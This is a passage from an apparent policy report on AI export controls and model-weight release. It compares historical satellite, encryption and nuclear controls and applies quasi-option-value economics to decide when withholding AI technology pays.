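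Nvidia's income did not suffer much either. Its data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year without China, because chips were scarce and other customers bought whatever China did not get. Nvidia says the lasting harm is that Chinese rivals gained developers and customers while it was shut out, and can now use them to compete worldwide. Supporters of diffusion care most about keeping those developers and customers, and nobody has measured that benefit well. An estimate of φ based on sales alone may therefore be too high for Nvidia's shareholders and too low for a government that wanted the world to build on American technology.

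### Satellites

The United States restricted exports of commercial satellites as munitions for 15 years, long enough to see how the market responded. In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration moved satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. Investigators then found that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had given Chinese engineers technical help after failed rocket launches. Congress put satellites back on the munitions list through the annual defence bill, effective March 1999.

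The munitions rules (ITAR) applied to any foreign satellite containing even one listed American part. A European manufacturer that used such a part needed US government permission to launch the satellite on a Chinese rocket or to resell it. Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite without listed parts and advertised it as "ITAR-free". The first flew on a Chinese rocket in 2005, and at least half a dozen had been launched by 2012. In 2004 the European Space Agency began funding European replacements for components it had been buying from the United States.

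An industry figure that campaigners often quoted put the American share of the world satellite market at 73 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2005. The export controls cannot explain the whole decline, because the telecommunications crash of 2000 cut orders everywhere and European manufacturers were already improving. American companies surveyed by the Commerce Department in 2007 attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to the controls, or nearly $600 million a year. The companies disliked the controls and had little reason to understate their losses, yet the total is modest compared with a 48-point fall in market share.

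In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites did not need to be on the munitions list. Congress gave the president power to remove them in January 2013, and the new rules took effect in 2014. American companies could again sell to allies under ordinary licences. The 2013 law kept the ban on China, and a satellite bound for China still may not contain any part on the Commerce Department's new satellite list.

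European suppliers still advertise parts as ITAR-free more than a decade after the rules were relaxed, to customers who remember the delays or fear that the rules will return. But the substitution was incomplete. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled parts without the proper licences, and some of those parts had ended up in the supposedly ITAR-free satellites. Thales dropped the product line. American companies have since regained a commanding position in commercial satellites, mostly because SpaceX builds and launches thousands of its own, which has little to do with the change in the rules. This suggests that a country can permanently lose an old market and still lead in a new one.

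### Encryption

Almost the opposite happened with encryption. American companies recovered commercially, but the restriction left a technical flaw that lasted 15 years after the government lifted the restriction.

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so software companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the export version in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

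Foreign companies sold the kinds of encryption that export limits kept American companies from selling abroad. A team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. The South African company Thawte began as an attempt to sell a secure web server free of those limits. The US government had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single review.

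American companies still made the dominant browsers and operating systems at that point, so they could put strong encryption into products that people abroad already used. VeriSign, an American company, bought Thawte for $575 million in stock. When Bruce Schneier and colleagues counted again in 2016, two-thirds of the 865 products they found came from outside the United States, so foreign expertise had lasted. But a count of products is weak evidence of who uses them, and φ looks small on the commercial side.

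The technical side went worse. Web servers had to communicate with both versions of the browser, so programmers built the weak "export-grade" codes into the software that ran them. After 2000 nobody needed these codes, but few people removed them. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection. An attacker on the network alters the request so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
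2. The server still supports it and replies with a weak 512-bit key.
3. A bug in many browsers makes them accept the weak key, although they never asked for it.
4. The attacker works out the secret half of the key, which took about seven and a half hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same key for long periods, so one such effort exposed many connections.

When the researchers announced the attack, more than a third of the websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the public site of the National Security Agency. The agency had been among the strongest supporters of the controls. Two months later another team described a similar attack, Logjam, which affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites. Researchers demonstrated both attacks, but there is no good public record of how often criminals used them.

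Chips with built-in licences could leave a similar problem behind. If Congress required them and later repealed the law, owners would have to trust a signing key that the government no longer had a reason to protect.

### Reactors and fuel

Civil nuclear power is the oldest case, and the only one in which the holder tried to take the technology back after relaxing the control. The United States banned almost all sharing of nuclear technology in 1946, even with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb. Britain and the Soviet Union both developed it without American cooperation. President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in December 1953, and a 1954 law allowed exports to countries that promised peaceful use.

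This went well for the United States. Britain had an early lead in electricity from gas-cooled reactors, but the American light-water design won most of the Western market within about 15 years. France, which had its own gas-cooled type, switched to a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse around 1970. The United States lost little permanently by withholding the technology for eight years, partly because its rivals were small and partly because it also sold cheap enriched uranium to fuel the reactors.

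Buyers of that fuel later reacted quickly to doubts about supply. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new enrichment contracts and left some existing ones in doubt, because its plants had no spare capacity. A 1978 law added stricter conditions, some of which applied to countries that had already signed agreements. European governments were already building their own enrichment plants, and these events brought them customers. The American share of the non-communist market fell from nearly all of it in the early 1970s to roughly half by the mid-1980s. The United States had agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station until 1993, but shipments stopped after the 1978 law, and France took over as supplier in the early 1980s.

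The United States recalled only part of the highly enriched uranium it had sent abroad, which can be used in bombs as well as reactors. From the 1950s it had exported about 17,500 kilograms, much of it for research reactors. In 1996 it began a programme to bring spent fuel home. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in 2004 that the programme covered only about 5,200 kilograms and that the department would probably recover about half of that. This is around 15 per cent of what the country had exported, although reactors had consumed some of the rest.

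Uranium can be shipped back to its supplier. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. By then, more than a thousand Indian scientists had trained in American nuclear laboratories, and what they had learned could not be taken back. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967 and stopped providing fuel after the 1979 revolution. In 2010, Iran gave the need to fuel that reactor as its reason for enriching uranium to 20 per cent, a large step towards weapons grade.

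### Buyers and rivals

In these cases φ stays above zero mostly because of how buyers behave once they have been cut off. A satellite operator or an electricity company plans 15 or more years ahead, so it cares about what a supplier might do later as well as what the supplier sells today. Lifting a control does not remove that worry, because it shows that the rules can change again. Washington banned sales to China of the A100 and H100 in 2022, the A800 and H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025, so a Chinese company considering the H200 in 2026 would reasonably have expected a fourth ban. Nvidia says that customers outside China have also begun to "design-out" American chips to avoid the burden and risk of compliance, much as Alcatel did with satellite parts. The company has an interest in saying so and gives no numbers.

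Buyers can overcome this distrust if the product is good enough. American reactors and browsers won customers after years of controls, when foreign alternatives were scarce or worse. The ITAR-free satellite sold because it was about as good as the American one. φ therefore depends on how long denial lasts, since rivals use the time to improve. Huawei would probably have lost customers to Nvidia if Washington and Beijing had both allowed free sales in 2023, but it might keep many of them if free sales began in 2030.

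A rival industry that has grown behind an export control also gains political support. Chinese chipmakers want Beijing to keep restricting the H200 because the restrictions shield them from American competition, and European component makers did not want ITAR relaxed for the same reason. When a country lifts its own control, the other side may have imposed one in its place.

### Who keeps a control in place

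The second premise requires that whoever imposed a control can also lift it. This was not true of satellites, because Congress had written the transfer into law and presidents who wanted to ease the rules could not. The law stayed in force for almost 14 years, and for much of that time it mainly affected sales to allies. Few legislators wanted to vote for a change that an opponent could call helping China. The executive branch had made the encryption rules itself, and it relaxed them within about four years of moving them to the Commerce Department, after industry and many members of Congress had turned against them.

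Chip controls, like those on encryption, have so far been easy to relax. One administration imposed the H20 ban and dropped it three months later. Officials told The Wire China that Commerce had put trade talks with Beijing ahead of export controls, and that the National Security Council had lost many of the specialists who used to shape the policy. The controls may therefore have been relaxed for reasons that have little to do with evidence about AI.

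Congress is trying to change that. Both parties supported the 2022 controls, and many Republicans wanted stricter ones. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. Microsoft, a large buyer, supported it. Congress left it out of that year's final defence bill, but legislators hope to attach chip measures to the next one, including a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. The satellite law took the same route in 1998, passing as part of the annual defence bill after revelations about technology reaching China.

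A law of that kind would make denial more credible and stop a president from trading chips for an unrelated concession. It would also weaken the claim that withholding keeps options open, because a later president who learned that AI was a general-purpose technology would need an act of Congress to relax the ban. A clause ending the ban after a fixed period unless Congress renewed it would keep more options open, but the satellite law had no such clause.

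Interests can also work against a control. American makers of chip equipment complied with the rules but persuaded officials to keep them narrow, and they kept selling a great deal to China. How long a control lasts may depend mainly on how well organised those who lose from it are. Nvidia was the world's most valuable company when Huang won the H20 and H200 decisions in person. Few of the companies that lost satellite sales had similar access.

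### How AI differs from the older cases

AI chips age much faster than satellites or reactors. Choosing a French satellite in 2005 committed the buyer for 15 years, while a buyer of Chinese chips today will choose again in three or four. This should make φ smaller, because the seller gets frequent chances to win a customer back. But the software written for a chip lasts longer than the chip. Once Chinese companies have adapted their tools to Huawei's hardware, each later purchase of Huawei chips becomes easier. This is closer to the encryption case, in which code written to comply with a control remained after the control ended.

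For chips, the main buyer, China, is also the main rival. Satellite operators, foreign web users and European electricity companies were customers the United States wanted, and their governments rarely stopped them from buying American. China's government regards dependence on American chips as a danger in itself. φ for chip sales to China may therefore be high whatever Washington does, which lowers the cost of withholding. If Beijing was going to shut Nvidia out anyway, the controls forfeited only the sales Nvidia would have made before then. The lasting cost is likely to be larger in countries such as India or Brazil, which have no rival industry to protect and where customers have a real choice. Washington has mostly spared these countries by rescinding the Diffusion Rule before it took effect, although the remote-access rule has now brought licence requirements to Brazil and parts of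 Southeast Asia.

Model weights are easier to release late than chips, because downloads don't need customs approval and copies don't have to be manufactured. But a company that waits may not regain its place among developers. OpenAI published no open language model between 2019 and 2025, and in those years many programmers built their tools around Alibaba's Qwen and other Chinese models. An American company that now releases its weights faces no import ban, but it has to persuade those programmers to switch.

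## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

A holder that withholds AI can usually lift the control later, although it may not recover everything it gave up, and the protection weakens while it waits. In exchange, it gains time to learn whether the technology is dangerous in a rival's hands. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about developing wild land worked out how to value that time. Their method shows how sure a holder needs to be before withholding makes sense.

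### Quasi-option value

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its net present value is positive, meaning that its expected benefits exceed its costs after discounting later years. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest to explain what this rule can miss. A landowner could clear the forest for farming, but nobody knows yet how valuable its plants are. If the owner waits until botanists have examined the plants, their findings can still affect the decision, which can't be undone once the forest is cleared. The ordinary rule leaves out this benefit of waiting because it compares clearing now only with never clearing.

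Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity with uncertain and irreversible effects to some extent. In a similar result published the same year, Claude Henry showed that a rational person who expects better information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found in a laboratory that people seem to behave this way too.

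The value that the ordinary rule leaves out is called quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it with two periods. Someone can take an irreversible step in period one, or hold off and decide again in period two, when the truth is known. The definition needs four quantities, renamed here for ease of reading:

- Go: the expected value of taking the step now.
- Never: the expected value of never taking it.
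- Blind: the expected value of holding off now and choosing in period two without having learned anything.
- Learn: the expected value of holding off now, learning the truth, and then choosing.

Three differences follow:

net present value = Go − Never

simple option value = Blind − Never

quasi-option value = Learn − Blind

Simple option value is the gain from being able to act later, even with no new information. Quasi-option value is the additional gain from learning. Their sum is Learn − Never, so the step is worth taking now only if its net present value is greater than that sum, or equivalently, if Go exceeds Learn.

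In an example from Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), a firm can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Pindyck calculates the values of building now and of waiting, and the other two values follow from the same numbers.

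| Plan | How to calculate it | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Go: build now | $100 now, plus $1,000 for all later years, minus $800 | $300 |
| Never build | | $0 |
| Blind: build next year whatever the price | $300, one year later | $273 |
| Learn: build next year only if the price rises | Half of $850, one year later | $386 |

The firm should wait, although building now would make a profit. Quasi-option value is Learn minus Blind, or just under $114.

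### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Pindyck arrives at a smaller figure, $86, for the value of being able to wait. That is the measure which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later made standard in the study of investment. They compare a chance to invest with a financial call option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, so it should count the lost option as one of the costs of investing. Traeger writes their measure as:

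Dixit–Pindyck option value = max{Go, Learn} − max{Go, Never}

The value of waiting is the gain from being able to choose between now and later, rather than between now and never. For the factory, this is $386 − $300 = $86. Waiting a year without learning anything would cost the firm about $27, the difference between $300 and $273. The firm gains $114 by learning, which leaves about $86 after subtracting that cost.

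Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value were equivalent. Later work corrected this, and Traeger gives the general relation between them. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits. The Dixit–Pindyck value is what remains after subtracting the cost of waiting, and it is zero if waiting is not worthwhile.

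Withholding AI can have quasi-option value, which is never negative, even when release is the better choice. In Pindyck's example, the firm should wait only if the factory costs more than $642. If it cost $600 instead of $800, the firm would still gain about $23 from learning, but it would lose more by delaying, so it should build at once. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a fellow economist who had confused the question of whether waiting has quasi-option value with the question of whether waiting is better. They quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

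Adding quasi-option value to a calculation that already allows for learning would count the value of learning twice. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, which corrects calculations that ignore the prospect of better information.

In Commey's model, by contrast, the laboratory commits to a release policy at the start and never learns anything that would change it, so it has no option to lose by releasing. Commey instead subtracts a one-time welfare penalty from open release for harm that persists because nobody can recall the copies. The baseline penalty is 0.38 units for weights with safeguards and 0.52 for weights with few restrictions. Commey assumes these values rather than deriving them. In a model with learning, part of the penalty can be derived from the decisions that a release rules out.

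### What has to be true for waiting to pay

A holder gains from learning only if it is uncertain and evidence that could change its decision arrives in time. A government that would keep its export controls whatever it learned gains nothing from another year of study. The OECD similarly notes that delay brings no benefit if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

The value of waiting also depends on where the evidence comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which does not require taking the irreversible step, from dependent learning, which does. Biologists can look for medicines in a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill before it knows whether there is oil under the seabed. An AI laboratory can keep a model's weights private while it tests whether the model finds software flaws. But a chipmaker can hardly find out how many Brazilian companies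 would build on its chips without selling them some. Fisher and Hanemann agree that if learning depends on the step, the case for taking at least part of it becomes stronger.

Finally, the person must be unable to undo the step but able to take it later. Pindyck gives two cases in which the person can't take it later: a patent that is about to expire, and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. A chip seller that expects a customer to sign a long contract with Huawei next month is in a similar position. Whether a step can be undone is often a matter of degree. The OECD notes that a farmer's successor can replant a cleared forest, but the new forest may look much like the original and still have a different ecology.

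### A two-period example for AI

The following example is this report's own. It uses round numbers for easy arithmetic, and none of them is an estimate.

A government or company holds an AI technology that it can release now or withhold. With probability p, the technology is dangerous in a rival's hands. Between periods one and two, the holder learns whether it is dangerous. Diffusion yields a benefit b in each period, from sales, influence and use by others. If the technology is dangerous and the rival has it, a harm L occurs in period two. There is no discounting, and for now the holder cannot withdraw a release.

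Withholding prevents only a share s of the harm, because the rival may have found a substitute by period two. If the holder withholds at first and then releases, it gets only (1−φ)b in period two, because some customers will have gone elsewhere. The holder's payoff in each case is:

| Choice in period one | AI is dangerous (probability p) | AI is safe (probability 1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2b − L | 2b |
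| Withhold, then decide | −(1−s)L | (1−φ)b |

The lower row assumes that the holder keeps withholding if the technology proves dangerous and releases it if not. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives:

value of releasing now = 2b − pL

value of withholding first = (1−p)(1−φ)b − p(1−s)L

Withholding first is better if:

(1−p)(1−φ)b − p(1−s)L > 2b − pL

Adding pL to both sides leaves psL on the left:

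(1−p)(1−φ)b + psL > 2b

Now multiply out the first term and collect everything containing p on the left. The right-hand side becomes 2b − (1−φ)b, which is (1+φ)b:

p[sL − (1−φ)b] > (1+φ)b

p > (1+φ)b / (sL − (1−φ)b)

The last step requires sL > (1−φ)b, which is also the condition under which a holder that discovers the danger would rather keep withholding the technology.

Suppose that b is 1 and L is 20, so the harm is as large as 20 periods of benefit. The formula gives the lowest probability of danger at which withholding first is the better choice:

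| Remaining effect of denial, s | No lasting cost (φ = 0) | Half the later benefit lost (φ = 0.5) | Denial can never be lifted (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 15.8% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 43% | 50% |

The right-hand column also shows what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend, since a holder that can never lift denial must choose between releasing now and never releasing. When s is 0.5, being able to lift denial without lasting loss lowers the threshold from 20 to 11 per cent. Between those figures, a holder that would release if it had to choose permanently should instead withhold for one period and see what happens.

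If a holder puts the danger at 15 per cent, with s at 0.5 and φ at 0, withholding forever would prevent an expected harm of 0.15 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.5, less than the two units of benefit it would give up. But withholding for one period gives up one unit for certain and leaves the holder an 85 per cent chance of collecting the other afterwards. Traeger's measures give the same answer and also show what happens on either side of the band.

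| Measure (s = 0.5, φ = 0) | p = 8% | p = 15% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value of release | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Simple option value | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 0 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Better choice in period one | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

At 8 per cent, the holder should still release now, even though it would learn something worth 0.72 by waiting. Releasing now is worth 1.2 more than never releasing, while waiting is worth 0.92 more, even with the simple option value included. At 25 per cent, the holder would withhold even if it ignored the prospect of learning. That prospect changes the decision only in the middle column.

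The threshold depends strongly on s. Once sL falls to 2b (here, when s is 0.1), the holder should release even if it is certain of the danger, because the harm it could still prevent is no greater than the benefits it would lose. At the decay rate that Commey assumes, s falls to about 0.39 after a year, which gives a threshold of about 15 per cent when φ is 0.

A single value of s averages over attackers who differ. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, from opportunists who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Opportunists have few substitutes, so withholding remains effective against them for longer. Suppose half of L comes from states, against which s is 0.2, and half from opportunists, against whom it is 0.9. The average s is then 0.55 and the threshold is 10 per cent, although withholding would do little against the states alone. The argument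 that rivals will get the capability anyway is therefore decisive for published weights only if those rivals account for most of the harm.

The threshold is just as sensitive to L, the number that people disagree about most. With s at 0.5 and φ at 0, halving L to 10 raises the threshold from 11 to 25 per cent, and doubling it to 40 lowers the threshold to about 5 per cent. Completely removing the option to lift denial has a smaller effect than halving L. Similarly, the OECD reports that in a study of forests in Costa Rica, uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The OECD warns that there are few such studies, so this may not hold generally. Even so, people who concentrate on irreversibility when debating AI may be neglecting the size of the harm, which affects the answer more.

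### When a release can be withdrawn

The example so far fits published weights. With chips and hosted access, the holder can stop supply when it learns of the danger. Let r be the share of the harm that it can still avoid by stopping supply. Doing so also ends the period-two benefit.

A holder that releases now gets b in period one. If the technology is safe, it gets b again in period two. If the technology is dangerous, the holder withdraws it and suffers (1−r)L:

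value of releasing now = b + (1−p)b − p(1−r)L

The value of withholding first is the same as before. Withholding is better if:

(1−p)(1−φ)b − p(1−s)L > b + (1−p)b − p(1−r)L

Move the harm terms to the left and the benefit terms to the right. On the left, p(1−r)L − p(1−s)L is p(s−r)L. On the right, b + (1−p)b − (1−p)(1−φ)b is b + (1−p)φb. So withholding wins when:

p(s−r)L > b[1 + (1−p)φ]

The left side is the extra harm that the holder expects to prevent by withholding from the start instead of releasing and then withdrawing. The right side is what this protection costs. The holder loses the first period's benefit for certain, and if the technology turns out to be safe, it also loses the share φ of the second period's benefit. Solving for p gives:

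p > (1+φ)b / ((s−r)L + φb)

This formula applies only if the holder would withdraw a dangerous technology, which requires rL to exceed b. With the numbers above, r has to be more than 0.05. Below that, withdrawing gives up more than it saves, so the holder leaves the technology in place and the earlier formula applies.

| Form of release (s = 0.5, φ = 0) | r | Withhold first if p is above |
|---|---|---|
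| Published weights | 0 | 11% |
| Chips | 0.3 | 25% |
| Hosted access, after some distillation | 0.4 | 50% |
| Hosted access, fully recoverable | 0.5 | No value of p |

The values of r are illustrative. The true value for chips depends on whether the danger comes from one trained model or from steady use. If φ is 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold for chips rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

The holder has no reason to withhold hosted access if r equals s, because releasing and then withdrawing protects the holder just as well as withholding from the start, and the holder earns b in the meantime. r could exceed s if a rival with good hosted access puts less effort into building a substitute. More often, distillation will leave r a little below s. Once the gap falls to 0.05, the harm that withholding would prevent is worth no more than the benefit lost in period one, even if the holder is certain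 of the danger.

The case for withholding therefore depends on the gap between s and r. If a holder cannot recall a release at all but most rivals already have a substitute, so that r is 0 and s is 0.05, no probability of danger justifies withholding. If a holder can recover 0.3 of the harm by stopping chip sales, but withholding from the start would prevent 0.9 of it, the threshold is about 8 per cent. That is lower than for the weights in the table, although the chip sale is easier to undo. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related criticism of the word in *Irreversibility* (2010). Because time runs in one direction, any loss is irreversible in some sense, so calling a step irreversible does not establish how much more care it requires.

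### Whether the holder will follow through

Both formulas assume that the holder acts on what it learns. That is doubtful for governments. American satellites, for example, spent 14 years on the munitions list. If a holder has only an even chance of lifting denial when the technology proves safe, it should expect half of the later benefit, even if every customer would come back. This has the same effect as a φ of 0.5 and, with s at 0.5 and no recall, raises the threshold for withholding from 11 to 15.8 per cent.

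By contrast, doubt about whether a seller would withdraw lowers the threshold. Suppose that a government sells chips with an r of 0.3 and promises to stop if they prove dangerous, but exporters would have an even chance of persuading it not to. If sales continue, the government gets the second period's benefit and suffers the full harm. The threshold falls from 25 per cent, the figure for a seller that always keeps its promise, to about 15 per cent, which is closer to the figure for published weights. A government that justifies a sale by saying it can stop later therefore has to show that it would do so.

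### Releasing a little at a time

A holder can also release part of the technology, by selling fewer chips or serving fewer customers. In the example above, this would never be the best choice. If releasing a tenth of the technology brings a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, the same threshold applies to each tenth, so the holder should release all of it or none. Partial release makes sense if the first part brings more benefit per unit of harm, for instance because it goes to allies. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some results about option value need modifying once partial development is possible.

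A limited release can also make sense as a way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies choosing between fully deploying AI, running a limited pilot and waiting. A pilot costs a little, but it teaches the company how well the technology works in its own organisation and keeps open the option of deploying later. Hosted access for a few customers could do the same for a holder of advanced AI, and would also earn it some money.

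*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that cannot run the technology itself. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale the technology up, and it can never scale it back. The firm learns both from scaling and from the passage of time, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. But it is too willing to take risks from society's point of view, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains.

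Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can do well with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that moves as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The firm may go more slowly. Because the firm is risk-tolerant, if it holds back, it has probably learned something that would make society want to hold back too. The cap gives the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. If the technology can take only a limited number of levels, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

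The proof does not establish how fast is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since people learned a great deal from continued scaling and more powerful systems had not yet caused significant harm. They leave open where to put the limit, who should decide, and how to enforce it. The American cap on H200 sales to China similarly limits volume, but it rises with purchases by American customers, whether or not anyone has learned more about the danger.

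## Models in which waiting can be the costlier mistake

The two-period example assumes that a holder can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to release, that evidence arrives while the holder withholds, and that withholding slows the people the holder fears. Other researchers' models drop one or more of these assumptions, and in some of them waiting is the worse mistake.

"Waiting" can mean opposite things. A government that has not yet denied others access to a technology continues to diffuse it while waiting, while a company that has not yet released a model continues to withhold it. Advising them to wait for evidence therefore amounts to advising them to continue what they are already doing.

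### Precautions that are also hard to undo

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, one favoring early action and the other favoring delay. Pollution that stays in a lake or the atmosphere is a reason to act early. The money a power company spends on equipment to clean its smoke is a reason to wait, because the company cannot get it back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Arrow and Fisher's argument concerned lasting damage. The economist Charles Kolstad added policy costs that cannot be recovered and found that uncertainty could then either raise or lower the amount of pollution society should allow at first.

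Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a numerical example of the conflict. A government can spend $2 billion to permanently end emissions of a pollutant. Factories emit 300,000 tons of it a year, and 2 per cent of the accumulated stock decays naturally each year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the damage from then on will be $10 or $30 a ton, with equal probability. Pindyck discounts at 4 per cent a year, so a dollar in ten years is worth 67.03 cents today.

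By acting now, the government avoids damage worth $2.5 billion, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours spending the $2 billion. Pindyck compares this with waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is high:

1. The government that waits pays ten years later, and only half the time. This saves $2 billion × (1 − ½ × 0.6703) = $1.330 billion.
2. Ten more years of emissions cost $2.5 billion × (1 − 0.6703) = $0.824 billion.
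3. If the damage turns out to be low, the government never acts and emissions continue. At that date the future damage is worth $1.25 billion, so the expected cost today is ½ × $1.25 billion × 0.6703 = $0.419 billion.

Waiting is better by 1.330 − 0.824 − 0.419 = $0.087 billion. Pindyck then changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Better choice | Margin ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
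| As above | Wait | 0.087 |
| Nature removes only 1 per cent of the stock a year | Act now | 0.162 |
| Damage turns out to be $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | 0.506 |
| Both of these changes | Wait | 0.341 |
| Government can cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90 per cent of the cost | Act now | 0.098 |

Acting early becomes better when the damage lasts longer, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. It also becomes better when the government can recover most of the policy's cost, because a mistaken precaution then wastes little.

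Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting. When the possible damage is $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is still $20, so the pollution emitted during the ten years does the same damage on average. If the damage turns out to be high, the government will act after ten years whether the figure is $30 or $40. The change matters only if the damage turns out to be low, because a government that acted at once will then have spent $2 billion to prevent nothing. Pindyck calls this the "good news principle".

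For AI, the principle means that a more frightening worst case justifies imposing denial sooner only if it raises the expected harm. People who fear a superweapon world usually think the expected harm is higher, so the principle does not refute them. But it does count against a government that cites its own uncertainty as the reason for acting early.

Pindyck also modeled a government that can act at any time but never learns the full truth. Even though the pollutant in this model never decays, with Pindyck's main parameter values the government should wait until the benefits of acting are more than twice the cost. Permanent damage alone therefore does not determine when to act if the precaution is also permanent.

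The government can also choose how much pollution to cut, with each further ton costing more to eliminate than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is better by $68 million, but if it costs $1,000, a partial cut now is better by $76 million. A comparable first step for AI would be a restriction that gives up little, such as guarding unpublished weights against theft.

### How far the comparison with pollution carries over

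In an AI version of this model, the policy is withholding the technology, the accumulated pollution is the technology that others already have, and the $2 billion is what the holder gives up by withholding. If the holder can win most of that back later, φ is small and the holder resembles the government that can recover 90 per cent of its costs and should act early. If buyers switch permanently to a rival's chips, φ is large and the holder has more reason to wait for evidence before withholding.

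Old technology loses importance over time, just as nature gradually removes a pollutant. The stock of Pindyck's pollutant shrinks by 2 per cent a year, whereas sold chips' share of the world's total computing can fall by more than half in a year. This favours delaying chip controls, provided that the harm comes from continuous use and not from one dangerous model that the buyer trains in the meantime. Published model weights are more like the long-lasting pollutant.

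The comparison with pollution fails in several ways, which do not all favour the same strategy. Pollution builds up gradually, so a government that acts a year late allows only one more year of emissions. A single published file gives everyone a complete copy of a model, so a holder that waits a month to withhold it can lose the whole benefit of withholding. This difference strengthens the case for withholding early.

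Waiting can also be the worse mistake because withholding becomes less effective over time. Pindyck's policy stops future emissions just as completely if the government adopts it ten years late, but if a holder starts withholding AI ten years late, rivals will have other sources and s may be close to zero.

Reactions to the policy weaken the case for early denial, because a country that cannot buy chips has a stronger reason to build its own. Banning a pollutant, by contrast, does not lead factories to invent new ones. In Pindyck's main example, the government commits to the whole cost of its policy at the start. A holder that withholds AI bears the cost over time and can stop withholding it, so denial is usually the more reversible precaution.

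### Learning by waiting and learning by use

After ten years, the government in Pindyck's model learns how bad the damage is, whatever it has done in the meantime. This is independent learning in Fisher and Hanemann's sense. When learning instead depends on taking the irreversible step, the case for taking it is stronger. How much stronger depends on whether research could supply the same information, which Fisher and Hanemann thought was often true in environmental disputes, and on how much of the step people have to take to learn it. For example, if one exploratory well shows whether there is oil, nobody needs to develop the whole field to find out.

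Two models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they treat learning differently. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back.

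Let p₀ be the initial probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is coming. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that there will be none. After t quiet years the probability is:

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman set p₀ at 20 per cent and λ at 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. The probability of disaster then falls to 8.4 per cent after 20 years without one and to 3.3 per cent after 40. A sector should adopt once its extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on p, λ, the chance of being unable to switch back (one half in the example) and the size of the lasting damage. The sectors that would do the least damage should adopt first.

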